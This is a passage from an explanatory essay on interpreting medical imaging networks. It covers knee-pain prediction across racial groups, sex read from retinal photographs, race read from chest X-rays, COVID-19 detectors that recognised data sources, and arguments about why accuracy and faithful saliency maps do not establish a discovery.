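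Pierson and colleagues called for tests in other populations, and a suitable collection now exists. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 503,261 X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black patients reported average knee pain of 4.7 and white patients 3.6. Chavoshi (2025) used 33,138 of these X-rays to compare how well several newer networks predict pain. The project tests whether images from ordinary care can predict pain at all, but it trains new networks and does not test the score that Pierson and colleagues developed. A replication would apply their score unchanged to the Emory patients and measure the racial gap again. The result might be worse even if the score is sound, because hospital staff record pain as one number and sometimes note only that it is somewhere in the leg.

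Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, found that physically demanding work and obesity each explain about a third of the difference in knee pain between people with more and less education, while psychological traits explain little. Demanding work and obesity could both damage a knee, so this fits the idea that much of the extra pain starts in the knee. The evidence is not entirely separate, because David Cutler was also one of Pierson's co-authors. It also does not show which features of the knee the network uses, and Pierson and colleagues say they do not know.

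### How much a plausible link counts

Most people would believe the pain result more readily even if both teams had run identical checks, because damage to a knee can hurt and nobody knows of a way for beans to alter one. Bayes' theorem shows how much difference such background knowledge should make. Let $R$ be the claim that a network detects a real effect or cause of the outcome in the knee, $N$ the claim that it does not, and $E$ the evidence. Then

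$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the link is real.

The same evidence can make a link with pain quite likely and still leave a link with beans very unlikely. As an illustration, suppose the evidence is five times as likely if a link is real as it is if there is no link. Someone might start with even odds for pain, and the evidence would raise these to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the same person started with odds of 1 to 999 for beans, the evidence would raise these to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%.

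The factor of five depends on the checks. A good AUC on more X-rays from the same archive is almost as likely with a shortcut as with a real link, so by itself it should barely change the odds. A model that relies on a site marker is less likely to succeed at a new site, so success there should change the odds more. Plausibility is separate from adjustment and cannot make up for a missing check. Knees very plausibly contain visible causes of pain, but a network could still predict pain by recognising the clinic.

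### The case against relying on plausibility

Starting from what seems plausible makes surprising truths harder to recognise. If beans really did change the knee, a researcher who began at 1 to 999 would dismiss good evidence for it. The starting odds are also a matter of judgement, because no measurement shows which are right. Someone who began at 1 to 99 would end at about 5%, ten times as high as the first researcher. Experts can also be inventive about mechanisms. A doctor who wanted to defend the beer network could point out that beer raises the risk of gout, which inflames joints.

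The history of the pain gap makes the objection more serious. Researchers found the stress explanation plausible partly because they trusted the standard grade to capture what was wrong with the knee. If Pierson and colleagues are right, that trust was misplaced, and background knowledge made a physical problem easier to miss in the patients whose knees the grade measured least accurately.

Enough evidence can overcome low starting odds, provided they are not zero. Five independent pieces of evidence, each five times more likely if the link is real than if it is not, would multiply odds of 1 to 999 by 3,125, raising the probability of a link from 0.1% to about 76%. Five tests on one archive would not be independent, because a single confounder could produce all five results. Plausibility is therefore a reasonable guide to how much evidence to require, but implausibility is a poor reason not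 to investigate. In Dartmouth Health's account, Hill similarly says that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use these models to discover new patterns.

People may also scrutinize a plausible result too little. This matters more for the pain score than for the prediction about beans, because the pain score could affect who gets surgery. Pierson and colleagues calculated that using their score instead of the standard grade could double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. This would help people whose pain doctors have underestimated if the score is sound, but if part of it comes from a shortcut, some patients could have an operation on the wrong grounds, and the mistake would be harder to notice because the result is plausible.

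## Sex read from retinal photographs and race read from X-rays

Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and the race a patient reports from a chest X-ray. The dispute over the knee X-rays was partly about whether such modest predictions meant anything, but the predictions of sex and race are accurate on so many sets of images that this doubt does not arise. Doctors hardly need either prediction, since they can ask the patient. But because the right answer is usually on record, researchers have been able to concentrate on what in the image reveals it.

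### Sex from a photograph of the eye

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye through the pupil. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the macula, which is responsible for detailed vision and has the fovea at its centre. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British research study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The networks were trained to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The AUC for sex was 0.97 on new patients from each source.

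Both sources had also supplied training images, so this was not a strict external validation. But Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, also reached 0.97, using four photographs per person from 3,000 people in Qatar. The photographs all came from one site and one type of camera, so the network could not have identified sex by recognising a clinic or type of camera used for more men than women.

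For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues built a network with Google software that lets doctors do so without writing code. The network scored 0.93 on UK Biobank photographs and classified 86.5% of them correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Nearly all of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, for whom the network was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the others. They infer that the fovea matters for the prediction. Disease there might hide a clue to the patient's sex, but it might also make the photograph unlike those the network had learned from, which showed mostly healthy eyes.

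The network also classified 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess. One person in the test had a recorded sex that differed from their genetic sex, and the network's prediction matched the genetic sex. This single match is suggestive but could easily be luck, because the network misclassified about one photograph in seven.

Because networks recognise sex so well, they can appear to detect other things that differ between men and women. Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to estimate testosterone from retinal photographs, and it accounted for 54% of the variation between people. When they trained networks on one sex alone, the figure fell to 4% for men and 3% for women. The smaller training sets did not cause this drop, since a network trained on a random half of the whole group still accounted for 48%. The original network had apparently recognised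 each person's sex and predicted a typical testosterone level for that sex. However, networks predicted age about as well within each sex as in the whole group.

### Vessel angles, colour and mascara

Poplin's heat maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. The maps came from separate, smaller networks because the researchers had not built the most accurate ones to produce them. Ophthalmologists offered many explanations, including the thickness of the optic nerve, the distance from the disc to the fovea and, less seriously, traces of mascara.

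A Japanese group led by Yamashita looked for sex differences in retinal photographs that people could measure. Earlier MRI research had found that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball than men's, which should bring the main upper and lower vessels closer together. Yamashita's group combined the angles and paths of the vessels with the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it, and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. The sample was only 111 photographs, mostly of young adults. According to later researchers, the group also tested about 40 measurements on the same images without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

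Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, replied with their own network, which classified 82.9% of UK Biobank photographs correctly. They used it to test several explanations, including a genetic one. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, so the light-sensitive cells of a woman's retina might form a faint mosaic. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they would have no mosaic. If the network had relied on the mosaic, it should have classified them as male. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the explanation.

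They also marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and the distance between them overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. In 80% of cases, covering small parts of the image around the disc strongly affected the network's prediction. When the researchers examined hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed the angles between vessels near the disc and found that these correlated with sex. The other group had found the same feature by studying anatomy.

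The studies disagreed about colour, probably because of how Dieck's group prepared the photographs. The group subtracted a blurred copy from each one, which sharpens the vessels but removes most of the gradual variation in colour that a network could otherwise use. The network's predictions for raw and prepared photographs overlapped little, which Dieck and colleagues take as a sign that colour does contain information about sex. The features a network appears to need can therefore depend on how researchers process the photographs.

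### Fourteen guesses and two rounds of tests

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used a network's heat maps to form guesses, then tested those guesses without the network. They trained the network to tell sex from photographs of healthy eyes, and it scored 0.73 on new images from one source and 0.66 on images from another. They also adjusted the pixels in photographs to make the network's answer more strongly male or female, a cruder technique than the image generators other researchers have used. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and the optic disc became more prominent.

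From these pictures they wrote down 14 specific predictions, such as that men's vessels have more branches. They measured all 14 properties in 100 photographs the network had never processed, and nine differed significantly in the predicted direction. They then measured those nine again in 400 further photographs, and five held up. Some of the results are below, with each difference given in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary:

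| Property | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in men, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker retina around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
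| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

The differences shrank in the second round, which shows why it was necessary. In a small sample, chance makes some differences look larger than they are, and a researcher who keeps only the significant differences keeps many of the exaggerated ones. If the study had stopped after 100 photographs, it would have reported nine differences and greatly exaggerated most of them.

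Delavari and colleagues also allowed for having run nine tests in the second round. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the sexes do not really differ. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, in essence, multiplies the one in position $k$ by the number of tests divided by $k$:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = p_k \times \frac{9}{k}$$

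A result counts as significant only if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05. The strongest result was for branching points, where adjustment raised the p-value from about 0.0015 to 0.0136. Vessel length and vessel cover barely passed, at 0.045 and 0.048. The published figures match tests that count only differences in the predicted direction. Vessel length and vessel cover would have failed tests that count differences in both directions. The 500 photographs in the two rounds came from only 367 patients, and two eyes of one person are not independent evidence.

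The three stronger results are harder to dismiss, although two of them, branches and branching points, measure nearly the same thing. The source of the photographs had no record of ethnicity, so differences in background between the men and women could explain some of the difference in darkness around the disc. Each feature also separates the sexes only weakly. If the measurements follow bell curves, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations gives an AUC of only 0.58. These features could be part of what networks use, but they are far from explaining an AUC of 0.97.

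### Whether people can learn to do it

Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time, no better than chance, and 31 people with no experience of such images scored 52.0%. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

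By this measure, which is comparable with an AUC, trained people performed about as well as the study's own network on one set of photographs and somewhat worse on the other. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything that could be learned from the network. But equal scores do not show that, and people may have picked up cues during practice that were not in the presentation. A second group that practised without the presentation would have shown how much the described features helped.

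Dieck's group had less success with an online quiz. After a lesson on vessel angles and 50 practice photographs, 210 people averaged 54% correct, and the best reached about 70%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than anyone else. The quiz showed single photographs, which are harder to judge than pairs. Someone who is right about 66% of the time with pairs should be right about 62% of the time with single photographs, so the format explains only some of the gap. The photographs that people classified most confidently were not the ones the network classified with the highest confidence.

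People can learn to see some of the difference, but the best networks still do far better, and nobody has identified the features that explain the remaining gap.

### A hypothesis about diabetic eyes

In 2025, members of the same group applied the method to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* used 2,967 photographs, selected so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Ethnicity was not matched exactly, since 16% of the men's photographs and 9% of the women's came from white patients, but that difference is much too small to produce these AUCs.

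In diseased eyes, the heat maps mostly marked the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes they had marked the same structures for both sexes. The researchers therefore suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the advanced form in which new vessels grow. They present this only as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. Each map shows the areas that favoured the network's answer, so the maps for "female" and "male" could differ even if the disease affected both sexes alike. The maps also combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which can trace outlines in an image regardless of what the network has learned.

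Comparing how often men and women with diabetes develop each complication would test the hypothesis directly, without needing a network. The photographs in this study can't show whether it is true, because the researchers matched the two groups for severity, including the share of patients with the advanced form.

### Race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or white. They treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Radiologists generally assume they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Networks trained on one of three large collections of chest X-rays scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two. Other networks, which only had to distinguish Black from white patients,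 scored 0.92 on neck X-rays, 0.81 on mammograms and 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from elsewhere).

An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays had found an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the AUC was low because the study adjusted only the last layers of a network trained on other collections.

They then tested possible explanations in two ways. They either tried to predict race from a suspected factor without using the image, or removed the factor and checked whether the image network still worked:

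| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from recorded diagnoses alone | 0.61 and 0.57 in two collections |
| Disease | Use the image network only on patients with no recorded abnormality | 0.94 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Use chest X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.96 and 0.94 in two collections |
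| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.65 |

These results show that no single factor, as recorded, is the main explanation, but some of the exclusions are weaker than they look. Body mass index is a crude measure of build, and an X-ray shows much more of a person's shape. Clipping the brightest areas removes differences among the densest bones but leaves their outlines, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone tissue may have remained. When they trained a network on images chosen so that disease was equally common in each group, its AUC was 0.75, far below the usual figure. A smaller training set might explain the drop, but disease might also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

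### Images with little left to see

Researchers had blurred mammograms to test whether fine detail mattered. Gichoya and colleagues removed either the fine detail or the broad shapes from X-rays, then trained networks to identify race from what remained. The networks could still do this with blurred images until the images were badly degraded. They also did well with the broad shapes removed, even on images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays.

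AUCs stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and performance was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. With added noise, AUCs were 0.74 to 0.80. In most cases, the models did nearly as well with one-ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

People may have missed the remaining detail only because its contrast was too low, as with the filtered ImageNet photographs. The 4-by-4-pixel images are more puzzling because 16 pixels can't show the structure of a bone, though they can show how bright the chest is compared with the shoulders and background.

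That brightness depends on both the patient's body and how the hospital took and processed the image. A single change in contrast alters the broad shapes and fine detail in every part of an X-ray, so it could explain why information about race appears everywhere and no region matters most. Many small differences in anatomy could also explain this.

### Contrast and field of view

An X-ray detector records many more levels of brightness than the 256 in a typical stored image, so software has to choose which range to keep. This range is the contrast window. If it runs from $a$ to $b$, a reading $r$ inside it becomes

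$$g = 255 \times \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

Tissue with a reading of 3,000 becomes a mid-grey of about 128 with a window from 1,000 to 5,000, but a dark grey of about 64 with a window from 2,000 to 6,000. The field of view, or how much of the body the image includes, also varies. A wider view shows more of the arms and neck, and the lungs take up less of the picture.

Such settings could be associated with race without anyone intending it. For example, staff often use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to stand. If Black patients at a hospital more often arrived severely ill, more of their X-rays would come from that machine. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reported that settings such as the contrast window and the field of view shift networks' predictions of race. Lotter also found that lessening these influences reduced underdiagnosis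 bias, in which a network wrongly classifies patients from some groups as healthy more often than patients from other groups.

This establishes that settings contribute, but a shift in predictions does not measure how much of the AUC depends on them, since an equal shift for every patient would leave the ranking unchanged. Even a direct measurement would not give a single percentage. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that differences in anatomy put the two groups' averages 2 units apart while differences in settings add another 0.5. The AUC for a gap of $d$ units is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value:

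| What differs between the groups | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Anatomy only | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.96 |

In an invented network, settings alone raise the AUC from 0.50 to 0.64, about 30% of the total rise to 0.96. But removing them from the same network's full model lowers the AUC by only 0.04, about 9% of that rise.

Other evidence suggests that settings explain a minor part of the real result. Gichoya and colleagues found that the networks still predicted race well on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Staff can choose different settings on the same machine, so this does not fully rule out settings as an explanation. The networks also worked on CT scans, and CT scanners calibrate their measurements against water and air, which limits arbitrary differences in brightness. But the CT collections were small, and one outside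 group included only 23 Black patients.

### Later research on race in X-rays

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the information about race lies in an X-ray's shades of grey and not in physical structure. They replaced each X-ray with a count of how many pixels had each brightness, which discards every shape. Build and machine settings can also affect these counts, since denser tissue and a different exposure can both make an image brighter. They therefore also examined body mass index, the model of machine, the voltage and the exposure. Without such controls, a successful prediction from the counts could reflect either the body or the machine.

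Others have tried to reduce the information about race that networks take from images. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reported that randomly altering images during training (augmentation) made race harder for AI to detect. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) extends this research to how X-rays are prepared for networks that diagnose disease.

Recognising race is different from using it in a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that medical models appear to use this ability in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments measured only recognition. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured both recognition and missed diagnoses. The model it examined, trained on images and text, encoded substantially more information about race than radiologists could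 read from the same kind of X-ray. It also missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, with larger gaps between groups than the radiologists had. This is a reason for concern, though the two findings could occur together without one causing the other.

### When the answer is divided

If a network uses both anatomy and imaging settings, its prediction as a whole can't be classed as simply an artefact or a discovery, but each feature it uses can be. For instance, the angle between two retinal vessels is anatomical, while an X-ray's contrast window is an imaging setting. Researchers can also report how well the network performs without each feature, though the separate contributions may not add up to its total performance.

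Even a single measurement, such as the darkness of the retina around the optic disc, can reflect both the tissue and the camera's exposure. Delavari and colleagues partly corrected for exposure by shifting every photograph to the same average brightness before measuring. This works for a uniformly bright exposure, but not for a flash that lights the centre of the retina more strongly than the edges.

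Exposure settings may also depend on the patient's build, since many X-ray machines automatically adjust the exposure to the thickness of the body. A researcher who removes all differences in exposure would then also remove some information about build, and might wrongly conclude that build had never mattered. To separate the effects of exposure and build, one could X-ray a physical model of a chest at each exposure the hospital uses. Because the anatomy stays the same, any change in the network's score must come from the settings.

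## Why accuracy and a faithful explanation do not establish a discovery

Researchers who interpret a medical network usually want it to be reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens to patients. They also want their explanation of the network, such as a saliency map, to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what the network computes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even if the network and the explanation are both perfect in these respects, knowing which feature the network uses to predict a disease does not establish that the feature is part of the disease.

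### The argument step by step

Oh and Jin write $f$ for the phenomenon, $h$ for the network and $g$ for the explanation. Training makes the network approximate the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the network:

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

For the diabetes network, $f$ is the real relation between what an X-ray shows and whether the patient has diabetes, $h$ is the network's calculation, and $g$ is the heat map. The argument then runs as follows:

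1. To measure reliability, researchers compare the network's predictions with recorded outcomes.
2. To measure faithfulness, they compare the explanation with the network.
3. A claim to have discovered how a disease works is about its structure: what causes what, by which mechanism, and what would happen if some part of it changed.
4. Neither comparison uses any information about that structure, so both can give a perfect result whether the claim is true or false.
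5. Together, therefore, they do not justify the claim.

One might object that the fourth step is too strong, because outcomes depend on how the disease works, so a network that relied on the wrong thing should eventually make mistakes. Oh and Jin reply with three cases. In each case, the network's predictions stay accurate in a wider range of conditions than in the one before.

### COVID-19 networks that recognised where an X-ray came from

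Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. Few X-rays of the new disease were available, so the groups took images with COVID-19 from one source and images without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, whereas in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues the hospital was only a strong clue. A system trained on such images can learn to recognise the data sets without learning anything about the disease, as the researcher Joseph Janizek explains in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

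DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether this had happened. They put together two collections, one like those the earlier groups had used and one that seemed safer:

| | Without COVID-19 | With COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First collection | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at the NIH in Maryland | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from figures in scientific papers and from websites |
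| Second collection | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the same region |

After removing unsuitable views, they trained networks of a common design on the first collection. These did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on the second collection. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own sources and badly on the other collection. Taking all the images from one region had not prevented the problem, perhaps because the two Spanish sources covered different hospitals and periods.

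DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. One was that large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models did no better. Another was that the labels meant different things, because X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

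Saliency maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters that indicate left and right, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test whether the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. They measured the change in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's estimated probability of disease. The letters from the positive image raised the log-odds of the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap lowered the log-odds of the positive image by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

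As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Patients' shoulders also tended to be at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show how strongly the network could respond to the letters and shoulders, but not how much of its overall accuracy depended on them.

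Oh and Jin stress that the saliency maps were faithful throughout. They marked the spurious letters in the same way as the genuine evidence in the lungs. The researchers could tell the two apart because they knew how the images were gathered and what radiologists look for. DeGrave and colleagues themselves conclude that hospitals should use such models only with explanation methods. Both views are reasonable. The maps drew attention to the letters, and everybody knows that a letter is not a symptom. If the maps had marked an unfamiliar texture in the bone, nobody would have known enough to tell whether it was spurious.

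### A confounder that every available patient shares

Testing at new hospitals revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks because some differences between the original sources did not exist there. Other misleading patterns, like the chest tube that reveals a collapsed lung, exist everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in positioning was similar in both of their collections. Networks that learned to recognise a patient's sex in one collection also recognised it well in the other, so any difference in COVID-19 rates between men and women could have helped the COVID-19 networks in both.

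For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That is a sensible guess, but they did not measure how much of the performance that remained on the external test depended on positioning. Some of the lost performance may also have come from real signs of the disease that looked different in the other hospitals' images.

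Oh and Jin take positioning to its logical limit. Suppose that in every population anyone can test, patients with the disease have their shoulders high in the picture and patients without it have them low. One model responds to disease in the lungs, and the other responds only to the shoulders:

| Patient | Disease | Shoulders | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses the shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
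| Any available patient with the disease | Yes | High | Positive | Positive |
| Any available patient without it | No | Low | Negative | Negative |
| A patient produced on purpose | Yes | Low | Positive | Negative |

A validation study records only predictions and outcomes. The two models make the same predictions for every available patient, so their AUCs are identical, and even a million more patients of the same kind would not distinguish them. The patient in the last row would, but such a patient never turns up by chance. Researchers would have to produce one, and to do that they would already have to suspect that the shoulders affect a model's predictions.

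Real confounders are seldom this perfect, but imperfect ones can be almost as hard to notice. Suppose that half of 10,000 patients have the disease and that the shoulders break the pattern in 2% of them. A model that uses the shoulders is then 98% accurate, and so beats one that detects the disease from the lungs with 90% accuracy. The model that uses the shoulders is wrong about all 200 exceptions. A researcher who suspected positioning could test those patients separately, but if nobody suspected it, nobody would know which 200 to examine.

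### A perfect predictor that works in its own way

Oh and Jin imagine two networks that give the right answer for every possible image, with no confounder involved. The internal steps of one correspond to the steps of the disease, while the other reaches the same answers by unrelated steps. A faithful explanation describes each network correctly. A scientist who takes that explanation as an account of the disease will be right in the first case and wrong in the second, although the grounds for the belief are the same in both. Even in the first case, the scientist is right only by luck and so does not have knowledge of the disease.

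The tide-predicting machines of the nineteenth century added up the motions of wheels and pulleys to draw the height of the tide at a port for months ahead. An exact description of the wheels would explain how a machine produced its predictions, but not what causes the tides. One of the wheels turned in time with the Moon, but only someone who already knew about the Moon's pull could have said what that meant.

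*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) is more optimistic. Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. The paper extends this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and argues that such systems may succeed because they accurately represent critical aspects of the world.

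This does not contradict Oh and Jin, who deny only that success by itself justifies a claim about structure. An argument from the best explanation also depends on how good the other explanations are. A protein's shape consists of the positions of thousands of atoms, and it is hard to think of a shortcut that would get them all right. But a diagnosis is a single yes or no, and a network can get it right by using a letter in the corner of an X-ray. The COVID-19 networks also did remarkably well on images from the sources they were trained on, and the best explanation was that they recognised those sources.

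Even a network that was right about every possible X-ray would only connect images with outcomes. It might predict diabetes perfectly from fat in the trunk, but we would still not know whether losing the fat prevents the disease, because X-rays do not show what effect losing it would have.

### Agreement between different networks

Researchers therefore need another kind of evidence, and Buckner suggests borrowing a method called triangulation from sociology, where no single method is fully trustworthy. Sociologists ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more when more than one method produces it. Similarly, researchers could train many kinds of network on the same data, and a feature that appeared in all of them would be less likely to be an artefact. However, Buckner notes that nobody knows which design choices produce which artefacts, so researchers cannot be sure which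 choices to vary.

Networks that use the same data can also rely on the same artefact. If five networks each have an independent 20% chance of producing an artefact through their own design, all five will do so only 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the images contain an artefact that predicts the disease, the chance that all five networks use it could be close to 20%.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that different networks easily learn the same shortcut. They took 46,894 chest X-rays from patients with no recorded abnormality and changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, so a network could tell the halves apart only by that change. They trained five network designs on this task, including a convolutional network from 2014 and a transformer from 2021. They then made the same change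 to the COVID-19 images in another collection, and all five networks separated these from the other images perfectly. Without the change, the networks' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56.

These trained networks can serve as detectors. On COVIDx, a public collection that others had used to develop COVID-19 models, the sharpness detector distinguished patients with COVID-19 from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector reached 0.81, though neither had been trained to recognize the disease. Five networks trained on COVIDx to diagnose COVID-19 could therefore give the same diagnoses while all using sharpness.

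False alarms can also inflate agreement among methods for detecting shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 such methods to the internal numbers that seven networks produced from the same collection of chest X-rays. For each network, six to eight methods reported traces of the patient's sex. But three of the 13 also raised an alarm on artificial data with nothing to find. Without those three, the count was three to five out of ten.

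Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have less in common. If a feature appears on X-rays, on CT scans and in tissue samples, X-ray software is unlikely to have produced it.

### Changing the image

Swapping the letters between X-rays was one intervention on the image. To separate the effect of the lungs from that of the shoulders, Oh and Jin suggest another: adding the disease to an image while keeping the positioning fixed. This works for pneumonia, because radiologists know what it looks like, but it can't work for a sign that nobody has identified, because nobody knows what to add.

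Researchers can still alter suspected confounders one at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the shoulders. They also used generated images to look for differences they had not thought of. But a feature that passes all these checks might still be an artefact of a confounder nobody tested.

### Hospitals where the confounder breaks

Oh and Jin also suggest finding a ward where staff position every patient the same way, sick or healthy. The shoulders would then carry no information about the disease, and a network that depended on them would fail.

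Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of patients can matter. They compared a model trained on COVIDx with one trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. They tested both on three outside collections:

| Training data | AUC on the same source | AUC on outside collections |
|---|---|---|
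| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Anyone who saw only the scores on the original sources would have chosen the wrong model. The Henry Ford model's steady performance is good evidence that it did not depend on a quirk of one hospital, but weaker evidence that it detects COVID-19 in the lungs. Some confounders, such as the use of portable machines for the sickest patients, can occur in any hospital. Zhang and colleagues tested only for differences in contrast and sharpness, and they acknowledge that other shortcuts may exist.

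### Changing the body

Buckner prefers to test whether something is an artefact by intervening on it, citing an idea from Plato often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power". Medication might have prevented the migraine aura he had while cycling through a forest, but it would not have changed the forest. The same test in medicine would be to change the feature in patients and see what happens to the disease. If patients in a trial lost fat from the trunk and fewer of them developed diabetes, that would be much better evidence of a cause than any heat map, provided the treatment did not also prevent diabetes in some other way.

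A good biomarker can fail this test, however. A fever indicates an infection, for example, even though bringing the fever down does not cure the infection. Buckner accepts that the test may be too strict, and that some sciences require only a pattern that holds across many situations.

Conversely, one could treat the disease and check whether the feature goes away. This would rule out the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays, because they have nothing to do with the patient's health. It might not rule out the shoulders, because a patient who recovers may also stand up straighter. The score of the model that uses the shoulders would then fall, as it would if the model were detecting the disease. To prevent this, staff would have to position the patient identically before and after treatment.

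Medicine has been misled in this way before. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, recalls the theory that bad air, or miasma, causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up filthy places often improved people's health, as the theory implied. But cleaning a sewer reduces both the smell and exposure to microbes, so better health afterwards could not show which had mattered. An intervention can only decide between two explanations if they predict different results. Germ theory became convincing only when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to microbes.

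### Building theory into the network

Researchers could also build their knowledge of a disease into the network from the start. For example, they could make it estimate lung damage first, and then predict the disease from that estimate alone. A faithful explanation of such a network would seem to describe a real step in the disease. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues for a version of this idea. It claims that ordinary networks do not represent the things they make predictions about, but that networks with constraints taken from scientific theory can.

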